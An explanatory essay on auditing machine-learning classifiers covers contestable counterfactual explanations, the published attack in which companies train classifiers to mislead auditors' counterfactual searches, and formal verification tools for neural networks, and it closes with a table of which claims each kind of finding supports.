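A counterfactual explanation may not have to be the closest one to support a complaint. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a more distant counterfactual is relevant if it changes a feature the decision may not legitimately depend on, and if the dependence is robust enough to justify a review. An auditor can test for such dependence without searching for counterfactuals, by changing only the gender on 300 fresh applications and counting the decisions that change. If none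 do, the rate of changed decisions among similar applicants is probably below 1%. The test wouldn't detect reliance on other features that stand in for gender, and the same paper warns that the effort required rises sharply when there are several forbidden features to examine.

### Classifiers trained to mislead the search

A dishonest company can also train the classifier itself to produce misleading counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes an auditor who measures how far refused men and refused women are from their counterfactuals. If the average distances are equal, both groups seem to face equally difficult changes. The researchers trained classifiers that pass this test even though one group has a much easier route to approval.

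The manipulation exploits local minima, where a gradient search can stop even if a much closer counterfactual exists elsewhere. The company trains the classifier in two stages:

1. It learns a small change δ together with the classifier, so that refused men come close to approval when someone adds δ to their applications. The classifier must also stay accurate.
2. It keeps δ fixed and continues training. Searches from the unaltered applications should now give men and women equal distances, while searches from men's applications with δ should end much closer.

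In the paper's loan example, δ changes a man's age by half a year. The company can add δ for the men it wants to favour, while the auditor sees only the equal distances.

The most extreme result came from applying Wachter and colleagues' search method to a dataset about violent crime in American communities. The average distance was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others. With δ, the distance for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of the original distance. In the other seven combinations of dataset and search method, the reported distance fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.5. For one of these, the printed group averages differ by 3.47, but the difference is printed as 0.06, so at least one figure must be wrong. Slack and colleagues say that the manipulation did not reduce accuracy, although their table shows losses of up to 3.3 percentage points.

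The 1.8 is a distance from the original input, so a counterfactual existed at about that distance, but the search returned one 20 times farther away. The auditor wrongly treated the search result as the closest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues recommend starting the search from several random points, whereas the main experiment started only from the original input. With a random start, the reduction fell to 4.3 times, and with random noise added to the original input, it fell to 1.2 times. In the last case, the manipulated classifier was also only 75.3% accurate, so the company would have given up accuracy for an attack that barely worked.

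Limiting the search to fewer features also made the manipulation less effective, as did using a network with a quarter of the parameters, although the smaller network's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. The attack assumes the company knows the auditor's search method. Slack and colleagues think this is often realistic, because public agencies tend to publish their tests.

Related attacks don't require changing the classifier. In "fairwashing", a company explains its decisions with a simpler model that makes similar decisions but appears fairer. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews later work proving that this remains possible even when outsiders can see the original model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls it an open challenge to design audits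 that withstand advanced manipulation. Error rates on an independent test set are harder to manipulate in this way, because they don't depend on a search or an explanation. But a company that can recognise the test cases could still treat them differently, so the auditor should choose them and keep them secret.

### Proofs that cover every input in a region

A search tests only the inputs it visits, while a logical proof can cover every input in a region. Ignatiev and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a decision, whatever the other features are. Minimal means that removing any value breaks the guarantee. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different decision.

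Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a high salary and no open loans. These are the two explanations for approval, and the two counterexamples are "no guarantor and a low salary" and "no guarantor and an open loan". Each counterexample contradicts each explanation on at least one feature. The researchers prove that this always holds. Otherwise, one applicant could satisfy both an explanation and a counterexample, and the bank would have to both approve and refuse her.

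This duality lets us compute the complete list of counterexamples from the complete list of explanations, or the reverse. The counterexamples are the smallest consistent combinations that reverse a value from each explanation. For a particular applicant, the counterexample that requires the least change gives the closest input with a different decision. The researchers call that input an adversarial example, but in Freiesleben's terms it is a counterfactual, because nobody has checked its true label.

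One experiment used a network that tells handwritten fives from sixes. Every pixel was black or white, and in a picture of a five, only a patch of 20 pixels could change. The program found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel that is enough to keep the decision at five, and one counterexample, which sets all 20 pixels to white. So only one of the 1,048,576 ways to fill the patch changes the decision to six, and a test of 300 random fillings would almost certainly miss it. However, pixels in digits written on real parcels don't vary at random, and a completely white patch could be much more common than one in a million. The proof identifies the filling that changes the decision, but the risk also depends on how often people's handwriting produces it.

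The method needs a lot of computation because each check is NP-hard and the lists can grow exponentially. Later methods therefore usually consider only small changes around one input. They look for a set of pixels that, if kept fixed, guarantees the decision will stay the same when each of the other pixels changes by at most ε. A verifier program tries to prove this or find a change that disproves it, but it often runs out of time on large networks.

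De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, stop treating these timeouts as proof that a pixel matters. Their method, FaVeX, separates pixels it has proved irrelevant from those for which it has found a change that flips the decision, and labels the rest unknown. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 nonlinear units and an ε of a quarter of the grey scale, computing an explanation under the standard definition took about four hours per image and left 452 of the 784 pixels in the explanation without finding any flips. Under the new definition, the computation took 74 minutes, found flips for 207 pixels and left 249 unknown. For small colour photographs, it took nearly two hours under the new definition. These are averages over only three images, and the networks were specially trained for provable robustness, which makes verification easier.

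*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gives up some precision for speed. It computes a limit on how much each pixel could reduce the lead of the winning class. If the lead is 5 and the limits for a group of pixels add up to at most 4, the program can mark the whole group as irrelevant at once. The limits are cautious, so the guarantee holds but the explanation may include pixels that don't matter. On one traffic-sign network, the program produced explanations of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for an earlier method, VeriX+. On another of the four networks, its explanations were larger than VeriX+'s, at 333 pixels compared with 313, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller.

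Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, about a fiftieth as many as a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead merges units to make a smaller network that is easier to check. An annual competition compares verifiers on common tasks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the following year. An engineer can use these comparisons to judge whether any tool is likely to handle a network like hers.

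Proofs seem more practical for loan applications than for photographs, which have far more features. The networks that Slack and colleagues manipulated had four layers of 200 units, making them much smaller than the digit classifier above, although they use a different kind of unit from the one FaVeX handles. An exact search for the closest counterfactual would have exposed the manipulation, so the researchers call for explanations that are guaranteed to be optimal.

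A complete proof shows only that the classifier's decision stays the same within one region around an input. If the classifier has misread a five as a six, it will keep misreading it after any change within that region. Rain may also blur the address far more than ε, and the proof doesn't cover changes that large. To estimate risk from such proofs, the engineer has to sample new parcels and count how many the classifier reads correctly and with a proof that covers the changes she expects.

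### Which claim each finding supports

| Finding | Claim it supports | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarial example | The classifier fails on at least this input | Estimate how often such inputs arrive, or how cheaply an attacker can make them |
| A short distance to the boundary | A small change in a particular direction alters this decision | Measure the error rate on inputs from actual use |
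| A search that finds no failure | This search found none near these inputs | Try stronger searches, or prove that none exists |
| A high concept score | A step along the concept vector would favour the true label | Change only that property in real or edited inputs and compare the decisions |
| A higher error rate in a group of fresh cases | The classifier does worse on such inputs | Estimate the group's share in use and the harm of its errors |
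| No error in 300 fresh, independent cases | The error rate for similar cases is below about 1%, with 95% confidence | Take separate samples of rare or high-harm groups |
| One counterfactual explanation | This change would alter this decision | Fix the selection rule in advance, and test forbidden features directly |
| Equal average distances for two groups | This search found equally distant counterfactuals for both | Repeat it with noise and random starts, or use an exact search |
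| A proof for a region around one input | No input in that region changes the decision | Check the true label, and find out how many inputs in use have such a guarantee |
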